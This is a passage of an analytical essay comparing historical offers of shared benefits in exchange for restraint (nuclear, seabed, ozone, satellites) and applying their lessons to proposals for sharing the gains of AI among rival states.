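|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | At least ten years | Three months for oil; nine years for a reactor | Grants from 1991, then project by project | Less than eight months |
| Specificity | A treaty to share unspecified benefits | Tons of oil, reactor capacity and a target year | Agreed extra costs, with three-year budgets | Ownership shares and a working service |
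| Control of delivery | The United States | An international consortium that depended on a few governments for money | A committee split equally between developed and developing countries | Comsat, with a majority of votes at first |
| Security stakes | Very high | Very high | Low | Low for satellites, higher for rockets |
| What the recipient did | Refused | Froze plutonium production for eight years, then built a bomb | Phased out most of the chemicals | Joined the network; Europe later built its own launcher |

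The offers that delivered benefits early did better than the one that did not. But four selected cases can only suggest that early delivery was the reason, and the two most successful offers also involved the lowest security stakes. The Multilateral Fund might have worked even with slower payments, because the trade rules were already pushing countries to join. Gorbachev had little use for an American shield, so faster delivery might not have persuaded him.

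The Agreed Framework is the most useful comparison because the stakes were high and part of the reward came early. North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen while the oil was arriving, even as the promised reactors fell years behind schedule. Within a month of the oil being cut off, it announced that it would restart the plants. However, the United States stopped the oil because of the dispute over uranium enrichment, and that dispute may also have ended the freeze.

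## Why did most of these promises fail?

The Agreed Framework may have collapsed because the promised reactors had been delayed too long, because North Korea no longer trusted Washington, or because its leaders had wanted a bomb all along. Most of the other cases also have several possible explanations. Testing an explanation means working out what else would be true if it were right, and looking for a case in which events went the other way.

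### Distance and distrust

If these promises failed mainly because the rewards were too far in the future, an earlier reward should produce more restraint, even from a government that fully trusts the giver. The Agreed Framework fits this explanation best, because the same governments dealt with each other throughout and the freeze lasted about as long as the oil deliveries, the prompt part of the reward. The NPT fits it worst, because nearly every country has joined even though its promise of civilian help has no date.

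Where distrust was the cause, a promise could fail as soon as the giver had a reason to break it. The clearest example is from 1946, when the United States ended the atomic collaboration it had promised Britain. Distrust explains Article V of the NPT least well, because the promise to share peaceful nuclear explosions failed without anyone having to break it.

Long delays and distrust usually occur together, but an invented example can separate their effects. A leading state promises a follower 30 out of a future prize of 100 if the follower stops competing. Neither government discounts the future, so 30 in ten years is worth as much to them as 30 today. The follower can enforce the promise only by threatening to compete again, and the leader will pay no more than renewed competition would cost it. That cost starts at 40 and falls by 10 each year that the follower holds back, as the gap between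 them widens.

| Payment due | Cost to the leader if the follower competes again | What the leader will pay |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 40 | 30 |
| After 1 year | 30 | 30 |
| After 2 years | 20 | 20 |
| After 3 years | 10 | 10 |
| After 4 years | 0 | 0 |

The promise is worthless after four years, even though the follower is perfectly patient. If the gap stayed the same, the follower could still count on the full 30 after twenty years. If the leader's whole advantage arrived at once, even a payment due next month would be worth nothing.

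In Powell's model of war, patience can make agreement harder. Suppose two states are dividing a steady flow of wealth, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the wealth. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 40 per cent of the flow, which is half of what survives. Next period its rival's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent. The rival could then secure 64 per cent by force, so it cannot credibly promise to leave the declining state more than 36 per cent from then on. The rival can also offer everything in the first period, but the more patient the declining state is, the less that one period makes up for the smaller share later.

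A declining state with a discount factor of 0.9 gives that first payment enough weight to value the whole offer at about 42 per cent, so it accepts. A state that does not discount the future at all values the offer at 36 per cent and war at 40, so it fights. With these war losses, agreement between very patient states breaks down whenever one side's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points. A government that turns down a distant reward may therefore care a great deal about the future.

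Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that there is another way caring about the future can hinder cooperation. States must first agree on one of several possible deals and then enforce it. Caring about the future helps with enforcement, because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. But it also makes better terms worth more and waiting easier to bear, which gives each side a reason to hold out until the other gives in.

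In one of Fearon's examples, two governments that discount the future by 10 per cent a year settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the slowest outcome his model allows. At 5 per cent, the average wait doubles from one year to two, and the chance of settling in the first year falls to about 39 per cent. The result depends partly on limiting the two sides to two possible deals. Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when they can propose any compromise.

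The seabed talks look like the kind of stand-off Fearon describes. The rules were meant to govern an industry for decades, and since nobody was mining yet, nobody lost income from the delay. However, Fearon himself cites the Law of the Sea as a negotiation that sheer complexity may have slowed.

### Security and the rival's share

A frightened government may refuse any amount of wealth if accepting it would leave a rival stronger. If this explains the failures, rivals should turn down even prompt and generous offers, while states with less to fear should accept modest ones. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear a partner will gain more and use the difference against them, even if they do not all want to come out on top. He quotes Kenneth Waltz, another realist, who wrote that insecure states must ask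 "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both will gain.

Other scholars thought this fear of a partner gaining more mattered only in contests over status or military security. Grieco saw it in economic cooperation too, and gave examples of extra payments that evened out the gains. Norway became interested in a Nordic economic union around 1970 partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank. But Norway and Sweden did not expect to fight each other, whereas an enemy might spend such a payment on weapons.

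Grieco's argument about relative gains does not easily explain why more than 180 countries accepted the NPT, which left five others with nuclear weapons. Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less among many states than between two helps to explain this. Alliances also help to explain it, because they protected several of the countries most able to build nuclear weapons.

In his reply to Grieco, Fearon argues that unequal gains can block a deal only if the state that gains more cannot promise not to exploit its advantage later, and if the two states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. On this view, fear of relative gains is a kind of commitment problem. Fearon also sets a stricter test for evidence of this fear, which must show that a state feared later threats or extortion, because wanting a bigger share is ordinary bargaining.

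By that test, the Baruch Plan fits best, since Soviet leaders expected the United States to use its atomic monopoly against them. The seabed dispute fits worst, because American officials had no reason to think that nickel royalties would make Zambia a military threat.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that security defeats such deals because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help an attacker. The Baruch Plan faced the same difficulty. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the failures, the paper argues, because a state can always prove its honesty by opening its territory. But if inspectors need access to nine sites in ten to detect a secret programme, and access to six in ten would show an enemy where to strike, no inspection schedule satisfies both sides. Nikita Khrushchev made the same point, saying that nobody can stop a mouse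 from going for the cheese, when an American diplomat assured him that inspectors would not spy.

This too is a commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot promise to ignore what it learns. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The model also leaves a role for shared wealth, because a reward that stops when inspectors catch a cheat makes cheating less attractive, so inspectors do not need to see as much. But the giver will not share so much that it would do better by racing.

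Coe and Vaynman find the conflict between openness and safety in three different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 even when it had nothing left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile treaty of 1987, signed fourteen months after Reykjavik, to a change in how dangerous both governments thought inspections would be. They expect the conflict to be severe for closed states with many military secrets, and the Soviet Union was such a state in 1946.

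### Who would control the benefit

A recipient may believe the wealth will come and still dislike depending on the people who will distribute it. If so, a blocking vote should matter more than a larger share. The best evidence for this is the seabed regime, which Germany and Britain joined after the 1994 Agreement gave industrial countries the power to block decisions. But the same agreement also met most of their other objections, so their decision to join can't be attributed to the voting rules alone.

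Intelsat fits this pattern least well. Its founding members accepted an American majority, but they quickly got a working service, and being outvoted on telephone traffic did not endanger them. European governments were much more concerned when the Americans tried to decide which satellites Europe could launch. Control by others seems to matter most when they can refuse a country something it may one day badly need.

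This explanation overlaps with distrust, because a giver that controls delivery can also change its mind. A hostile majority is a somewhat different danger, because it can use the rules against a member without breaking them. The Soviet Union feared this on the atomic control commission, and the United States feared it from a review of the seabed rules.

### Wealth that did not exist

Promoters overestimated both atomic power and seabed metals. If that was why the promises failed, they should have failed when the forecasts proved wrong, regardless of what the parties thought of each other. Article V of the NPT, which promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, is an almost pure example of this kind of failure.

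Disappointment with the technology explains the failure of the Baruch Plan least well, because the American consultants' forecasts were modest and the Soviet Union refused the plan before anyone could be disappointed. Disappointment did not undo the NPT either. Its members stayed after Article V's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions came to nothing, which suggests that most of them had other reasons for staying.

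An inflated forecast can also prolong negotiations, even before it proves wrong. In Fearon's model, a bargaining stand-off lasts longer when the gap between the better deal and the worse one is larger. Governments that expected a fortune from manganese nodules, which never came, had more reason to fight over each clause.

### Help that strengthens a competitor

Some benefits may have defeated the purpose of the bargain by making recipients better at competing. If so, we would expect recipients to turn the help into weapons, or givers to hold back whatever is most useful. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 is the best example of a recipient doing the former, and the export controls that followed are an example of givers holding back. Yugoslavia fits this explanation worst, since it received generous help and never came close to a bomb.

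The size of each concession may matter. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which one state gives up territory piece by piece, and each piece makes the other stronger. The two never fight as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War can break out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it sharply. In Powell's version the shift has to be large, again at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the wealth. A fellowship in nuclear medicine is a small concession, while an enrichment plant is much closer to the mountain pass.

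Governments want to limit a weapon without losing the civilian uses of the same technology, a dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Coe and Vaynman add that the more closely a weapon resembles civilian equipment, the more intrusive inspections have to be. In their example, a ban on producing bomb material needs less intrusive inspections than a ban on turning that material into bombs, because production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while bombs could be made at many military bases and the work could pass for ordinary explosives work. Dual-use technology can therefore spoil a bargain even if the recipient never misuses it, because the giver has to ask for more access than the recipient can safely allow.

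### Offers made for show

A government that made an offer only for propaganda would probably refuse compromises, leave important terms vague and do little to prepare for delivery. The Baruch Plan fits this pattern best, and the Soviet counter-proposals fit it nearly as well. The Agreed Framework fits it worst, because the United States and its partners spent heavily on it, shipping oil for years and eventually pouring concrete for a reactor.

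Insincerity may result from the other problems. Fearon argues that governments have no reason to bargain seriously when they expect that nobody could enforce a deal, though they may still make vague proposals for political effect. He cites a memorandum that Secretary of State Dulles wrote in June 1955, eighteen months after the Atoms for Peace speech. Dulles thought the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He supported a plan for each side to photograph the other from the air largely because it would relieve public pressure for disarmament while the Americans raced ahead.

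The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an arms race to any deal they could imagine reaching. Fearon reads the same evidence as showing that they decided to wait for better terms. A more generous Soviet offer might have worked if Fearon is right, but would have made little difference if Evangelista is.

Sincerity can also vary within one government. Zaidi and Dafoe found that people supported radical plans for controlling atomic energy for quite different reasons, some of them cynical. The scientists who helped design the Atomic Development Authority were sincere, whatever Baruch's team hoped to achieve.

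### How the cases compare

The table grades how strongly each obstacle was present. A strong obstacle in a bargain that succeeded counts against the explanation. The grades are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by one step.

| Case and outcome | Too distant | Not credible | Security | Control by others | Wealth overestimated | Helped recipients compete | For show |
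|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime promise to Britain (broken) | Weak | Strong | Some | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Baruch Plan (refused) | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Atoms for Peace (reactors delivered, arms race continued) | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some |
| NPT, civilian help (most members held back) | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
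| NPT, Article V (never delivered) | Some | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Seabed convention, 1982 (leading mining states stayed out) | Strong | Some | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Missile defence, 1986 (refused) | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
| Agreed Framework (held for eight years, then collapsed) | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak | Weak |
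| Multilateral Fund (mostly succeeded) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Intelsat's satellites (accepted) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |

Control by others was a strong obstacle in eight of the ten cases, including Intelsat and the NPT, so it poorly distinguishes the failures from the successes. The distance of the benefits is little better as an explanation, because the NPT's benefits were as remote as those of the seabed convention. Lack of credibility was a strong obstacle in four cases, and all four ended in refusal, a broken promise or collapse. It is therefore the most promising single explanation, but four cases are few, and security was also a strong obstacle in three of them.

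### Is "failed" too harsh?

A defender of these bargains could object that a refused offer is not always a failure. Refusing a poor offer can be sensible, and it does not rule out a better agreement. Gorbachev refused a share in missile defence and signed a treaty on missiles the next year.

Failure to deliver a promised benefit is not always a disaster, as the peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty show. North Korea never received its reactors, but for the United States, an eight-year freeze on the North's plutonium program was a considerable gain in exchange for some fuel oil.

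The third kind of failure, in which a recipient takes the benefit and keeps competing, is serious but uncommon. India and North Korea are the main examples, while far more NPT members never tried to build a bomb.

Several of these agreements restrained many countries, so the objection is right about the agreements as a whole, but it is less convincing about the promise of wealth. In these cases, no state with strong military reasons to compete stopped for good because of promised wealth alone. Where restraint lasted, it usually came with an alliance, a threat or a trade penalty, or the country had little to give up.

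### Explanations that the cases cannot separate

Lack of credibility and fear for security are the hardest causes to separate. Both were strong in the Baruch Plan, the missile defence offer and the Agreed Framework. If Fearon and Powell are right, both often arise because a stronger state could later ignore its promises. The United States' treatment of Britain in 1946 suggests that allies can break promises even when they do not fear each other, but it is a single case.

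It is nearly as hard to tell whether a promise failed because the wealth was far off or because it was overestimated. People have been predicting since the 1960s that seabed mining was a few years away, and until someone makes a profit from it, nobody can know whether the wealth is late or was overestimated. The Multilateral Fund does not help separate any of these pairs of obstacles, because it faced none of them to a serious degree.

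Fearon points out that governments rarely start serious negotiations when they expect the other side to cheat. Historians therefore see mostly the talks in which enforcement looked possible, and may underestimate how often distrust kept governments from making an offer at all.

Statements and decisions within each case can be better evidence of why the promises failed than the grades are. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch episode as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and they advise studying how people made their choices during it. Stalin began his crash programme before he had heard the offer, which points to security as the reason. Gorbachev doubted the promise to share missile defence because Washington already refused to sell him machinery, and that points to distrust. Weighing these two explanations properly would require a case in which dangerous rivals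 agreed on early benefits that only a breach by the recipient could stop. North Korea received oil early, but the governments paying for it could stop it whenever they chose.

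## Who proposes to share the gains of AI in exchange for restraint?

Nuclear power and seabed metals produced less wealth than their promoters expected, or produced it later. Some people who work on AI think its gains could be so large that rivals would have little reason to fight over how to divide them. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at a conference in London, and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same name. The title refers to what economists call Pareto improvements, changes that leave someone better off and nobody worse off.

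### A thousand times as much to divide

Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources. On a base-10 scale, every tenfold increase adds one unit, so going from $1 million to $10 million is worth as much as going from $10 million to $100 million. Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources and the total grows a thousandfold. A party that keeps its half gains 3.0 units. If it takes nine tenths instead, it gains only about 0.26 units more, while the other party still ends up with two hundred times what it had.

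| Each party starts with half | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from keeping half | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Gain from taking nine tenths | 0.43 | 3.26 |
| Change for the party left with one tenth | −0.52 | 2.30 |
| Chance of success that makes a grab worthwhile | 41 per cent | 92 per cent |

The reward for taking nine tenths is about a quarter of a unit in both columns. Growth changes how much a party risks by trying to take nearly everything, because the attempt may start a conflict. The last row assumes that a failed attempt leaves a party with only what it has today. If failure also destroyed nine tenths of that, the party would need a 94 per cent chance of success with thousandfold growth.

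The argument depends on governments foreseeing the growth and treating it as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen rounds of 50 per cent growth, and a government that took each round separately would face the left-hand column every time. But Drexler points out that the logarithm may understate his case. Most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling their income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, yet the formula treats the two doublings as equal.

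Drexler accepts that some things people want are positional, meaning their value depends on having more than others. He thinks abundance would ease rivalry over status, since large gaps in wealth could persist while everyone lived well. He is less confident about the desire for power over others, which he calls "problematic". He also maintains that one party's greater resources need not threaten another's security, because advanced technology could make defence reliable. He doesn't try to prove this and says it needs more investigation.

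A great deal depends on that claim about defence. If a government cares about its resources relative to a rival's, growth does not matter, because nine tenths against one tenth is a ratio of nine to one however large the total. If it gives that ratio the same weight as its own resources, again on a logarithmic scale, taking nine tenths would add 1.2 units instead of 0.26. A 71 per cent chance of success would then be enough to justify the attempt.

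Drexler wanted researchers to prepare draft agreements through unofficial diplomacy, so that governments would have them ready once they took explosive growth seriously. He did not propose terms for a restraint bargain.

### Offers to allies and poorer countries

The most detailed proposals come from AI policy researchers and are aimed mainly at countries that are not leading in AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 speech, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). They would share the benefits with other member countries, especially in the Global South, and members would jointly keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members.

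Benefit sharing is partly compensation for the cost of regulation. Members could choose from subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help write the terms from the start, and notes that some people in the Global South feel programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims.

The main sanction is expulsion, which would cut a country off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. But a country might also leave voluntarily and keep what it had received. It could still use chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but not a subscription to a model running in someone else's data centre.

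In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes rewarding restraint with access to advanced AI chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this rule would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would lose much of its purpose if developers learned to train frontier systems without huge numbers of chips.

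A country that can already buy chips would gain little from Belfield's agreement except protection from losing access to them. For such a country, the agreement resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures more than a promise of new wealth.

The research organisation Forethought proposes offering allies a share in the AI project itself. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the satellite consortium as a model for governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of mental work. The aims in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* include giving a single international project a monopoly on building AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

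Forethought proposes a joint AI project that the United States would run from day to day, with other countries having real influence over a small number of decisions. A small group of democracies would found it, with votes tied to ownership and the United States holding 52 per cent. In exchange for a stake and some say, partners would give up training frontier AI outside the project. The American majority makes the plan easier to sell in Washington, but the United States could outvote its partners on any decision the rules don't specially protect.

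Governments have made smaller offers. Dennis and colleagues describe an American partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024 to expand poorer countries' access to AI and their ability to use it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 made "shared benefits" one of its three basic principles, and promised poorer countries infrastructure as well as AI products and services. Both superpowers had a strategic reason to be generous, since recipients may be more likely to support the giver's approach to governing AI. They are using these offers to compete for partners, and neither is asking the other to slow down in return.

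Of the three forms of sharing that Dennis and colleagues distinguish, a country that wants its own AI industry will probably prefer development resources such as chips, data and expertise, which are also the hardest for the provider to take back. Access to finished systems can come with conditions that could make it harder for the recipient to develop its own, such as a ban on building competing models or a requirement to use the provider's cloud computers. Money is the most flexible, but a company or government has to agree to part with it.

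### What might a rival be offered?

China is hard to fit into these schemes. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join Chips for Peace, and notes that China has shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe while trying to build its own chip industry. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last of five phases for setting up a US-led frontier AI project. According to Dennis and colleagues, even the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were officially unavailable in China in January 2025.

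Dennis and colleagues consider an offer to rivals. If the United States gained a dominant lead, it might share some benefits on strict conditions, to reassure competitors that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder than helping allies. They give a modest example of sharing with a rival, in which the United States gives China data on the positions of objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. This is cheap and protects American satellites too.

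*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) is more explicit about what each side would trade. Allies that control important parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, might get more American protection and money in return for supplying the United States and enforcing controls on its competitors. A competitor might get narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence in return for stopping some high-risk development and not stealing American model weights.

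Justen suggests that the United States could limit the danger of sharing AI by offering models one to three generations old, restricting how fast they run, or providing access through a connection it could cut off. These precautions would also make the offer less reliable for the recipient.

Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up its most advanced work, because the United States could later break the deal, keep control of a powerful technology and leave China with nothing. The United States might also have to share power, by giving China model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over important decisions. China could pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. The two countries might also place money or other assets with a third party, and whichever broke the agreement would forfeit its deposit.

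Even these arrangements might fail once one country's AI was so powerful that the country could break its promises with few consequences. A more immediate problem is that if governments expect to be compensated for slowing down, they have a reason to speed up first, so that they have more to bargain with.

### How sharing can bring a laggard back

A rival that accepts technology may become more willing to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology that neither fully understands. In each round, a state can deploy what it has or wait and perhaps learn more. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Losing is worse when the states are hostile, though never as bad as a disaster.

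A simplified example shows what help can do. Suppose the lagging state would suffer a loss of 100 from a disaster and 50 from losing the race. It has one chance to deploy, and if it waits or its attempt fails harmlessly, the leader wins. If it deploys its own technology, it has an 11 per cent chance of disaster, a 4 per cent chance of winning and an 85 per cent chance of harmless failure. Its expected loss is 0.11 × 100 + 0.85 × 50, or 53.5. Accepting defeat means a loss of only 50, so the state does not deploy.

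The leader then shares technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning to 30 per cent but makes deployment no safer. The laggard's expected loss from deploying falls to 0.11 × 100 + 0.59 × 50, or 40.5, and it now joins the race. The leader may then deploy sooner, hoping to win before its rival causes a disaster. If the two states were friendlier and the laggard's loss from losing the race were only 20, its expected loss from deploying would be 22.8, and it would still stay out.

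Sharing even more could make a hostile race safer again. A laggard that catches up completely can get the same performance from technology it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, catching up cuts the risk of disaster per attempt from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. The most dangerous help therefore makes a hostile state strong enough to gamble but leaves it too far behind to be careful. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a rule for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

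Sharing safety research can backfire in a similar way. In an example with fairly low hostility, the laggard can stay out when each attempt at full capability carries an 18 per cent risk of disaster. At 16 per cent, each attempt is slightly safer, but both states deploy the most capable version they have, so there are more attempts.

In this model the states respond only to their current positions, so neither can make its restraint depend on what the other does. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds that possibility. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

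Sharing knowledge could work where cash would fail. The leader would stop paying instalments once the laggard was no longer a threat, and a laggard paid all at once could take the money and resume racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to compete again, so the leader has a reason to keep honouring the deal. Stafford and Trager find that this can work even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

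However, the bargain may work only for certain gaps between the leader and the laggard. In one of the paper's examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to take its chances in the race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather race than share. The paper doesn't explain how real governments would count discoveries. The leader also keeps the final discovery, which brings transformative AI and a lasting advantage. A government that feared what its rival would do with that advantage might refuse the bargain, however much older technology it received.

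### A company's promise to step aside

Companies can promise restraint too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

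OpenAI offered to step aside for a competitor whose values and safety measures were good enough. It asked for nothing in return, so this was not a restraint bargain. The reward was a safer outcome. OpenAI would judge whether a competitor qualified, and no competitor could force it to step aside.

The pledge's present status is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published in April, leaves it out. Altman expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, which is a much looser commitment. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, because the charter, including the pledge, was still on the company's website in June. But a competitor would be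 unwise to rely on a promise that the company's newer statement of principles omits.

### What do the latest calls for restraint offer?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop governments and companies from building AI far more intelligent than people until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement together. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a serious risk.

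The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Countries would locate their AI chips and keep any group of more than 16 top-grade chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI systems.

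Other countries might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused to join could face sanctions. China would get joint leadership, the right to check American compliance, and a halt to American development. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks. They think a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

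| Proposal | Offer to allies and poorer countries | Offer to a direct rival | What recipients give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | AI access, computing capacity, training or cash | Possibly membership | Unregulated frontier AI |
| Belfield | Secure access to advanced chips | Agreements at a late stage | Freedom from outside certification |
| Forethought | Part-ownership and limited votes | No founding place | Frontier training outside the project |
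| Justen | Protection, money and monitored AI access | Defensive AI, perhaps some control | For a rival, high-risk development |
| Scher and colleagues | Security and AI infrastructure | An equal halt and joint leadership | Large training runs and some research |

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has made less sweeping proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI so that safety work could keep up. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of foreign data centres. Beijing dismissed the essay, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

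Denying China chips might give American companies more time to slow down safely. But if China is only months behind, it would not give up in Stafford and colleagues' model. A capable and hostile rival that falls further behind may take greater risks to win.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discussed principles for legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. In December, Amodei said he would back a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Such a freeze would raise R, the term in the acceptance condition for the immediate safety that comes from a rival's restraint. China would not have to believe an American promise about wealth that does not yet exist, but each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

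## Do the precedents apply to AI?

Chips for Peace and several other AI proposals borrow openly from nuclear history, and many researchers look to it for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Some examine the early years of atomic energy, when physicists tried to keep their research secret and governments discussed international control. Others examine deterrence and arms races, bodies such as the IAEA, or the regulation of power stations.

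Many of these researchers warn against copying any single institution. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and point to 1946 as evidence that governments can take radical plans seriously. Hatz argues that these uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. Hatz's choice of works favours that conclusion, because it leaves out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations.

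Hatz and a co-author have also studied Atoms for Peace as a model for AI. They doubt that governments could easily copy its central exchange of access to benefits for limits on dangerous uses. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. They also warn that withholding chips could deepen the divide between rival blocs and perhaps provoke an arms race.

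One proposed alternative to a general halt is "if-then commitments", which would let developers keep improving their models until tests revealed a capability that everyone had agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. This would require less at the start than a halt. But everyone would have to trust the tests, and a country close to the limit would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

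The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping the comparison. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that a few suppliers can deny to everyone else. Chips come closest, but they have reportedly been smuggled into China on a large scale, and better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage. Finally, even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

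Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected an IAEA for AI because AI and nuclear technology are so different. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an argument that nuclear controls depend on a sharp distinction between civil and military programmes, and that AI has no such distinction.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks this makes the nuclear case look tidier than it was. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that most proliferation crises involved disagreements over where it lay. India's "peaceful" explosion and Iran's enrichment programme are both examples. Jones, in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, accepts that nuclear weapons are unique but wants to adapt the tools governments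 developed to control them to AI.

The AI Frontiers commentary favors lessons from standard-setting bodies and from treaties such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention is an odd model for sharing wealth, because its original mining rules kept the leading mining countries from joining. Its navigation rules have been much more widely accepted.

The critics have a strong case against relying on chips as uranium's equivalent, because a supplier can reward restraint with chips only if the recipient can't easily get them elsewhere. But the main difficulties of a restraint bargain also arise when uranium isn't involved. Governments bargaining over nickel and rockets argued about who would control the benefits and whether the stronger side would keep its word.

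### Companies and products

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from atomic energy in the 1940s, starting with the role of private companies. The American government owned the early nuclear plants, so Truman could at least offer to hand them over. Private companies lead AI development, so a president who promised a rival part of their earnings would probably need Congress to tax them or buy a stake, which lowers q, the chance of delivery. The seabed talks and the Multilateral Fund are closer precedents on this point, because in both, governments promised technology that companies owned.

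A rival state may not care much whether a company or a government owns the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of Chinese military researchers who treated the achievements of DeepMind, the Google company whose program mastered the game of Go, as a sign of American state power. A company's lead could therefore alarm Beijing almost as much as a government's would, even though Washington would find the company's lead harder to share.

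AI also has useful products already, whereas in 1946 nobody knew whether atomic power would be profitable. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). A government could offer something valuable this year, so T, the delay, could be short. But a country that stopped competing would give up more than most countries did in 1946. A halt that applied only to new and larger models would require giving up less, because people could keep using existing ones.

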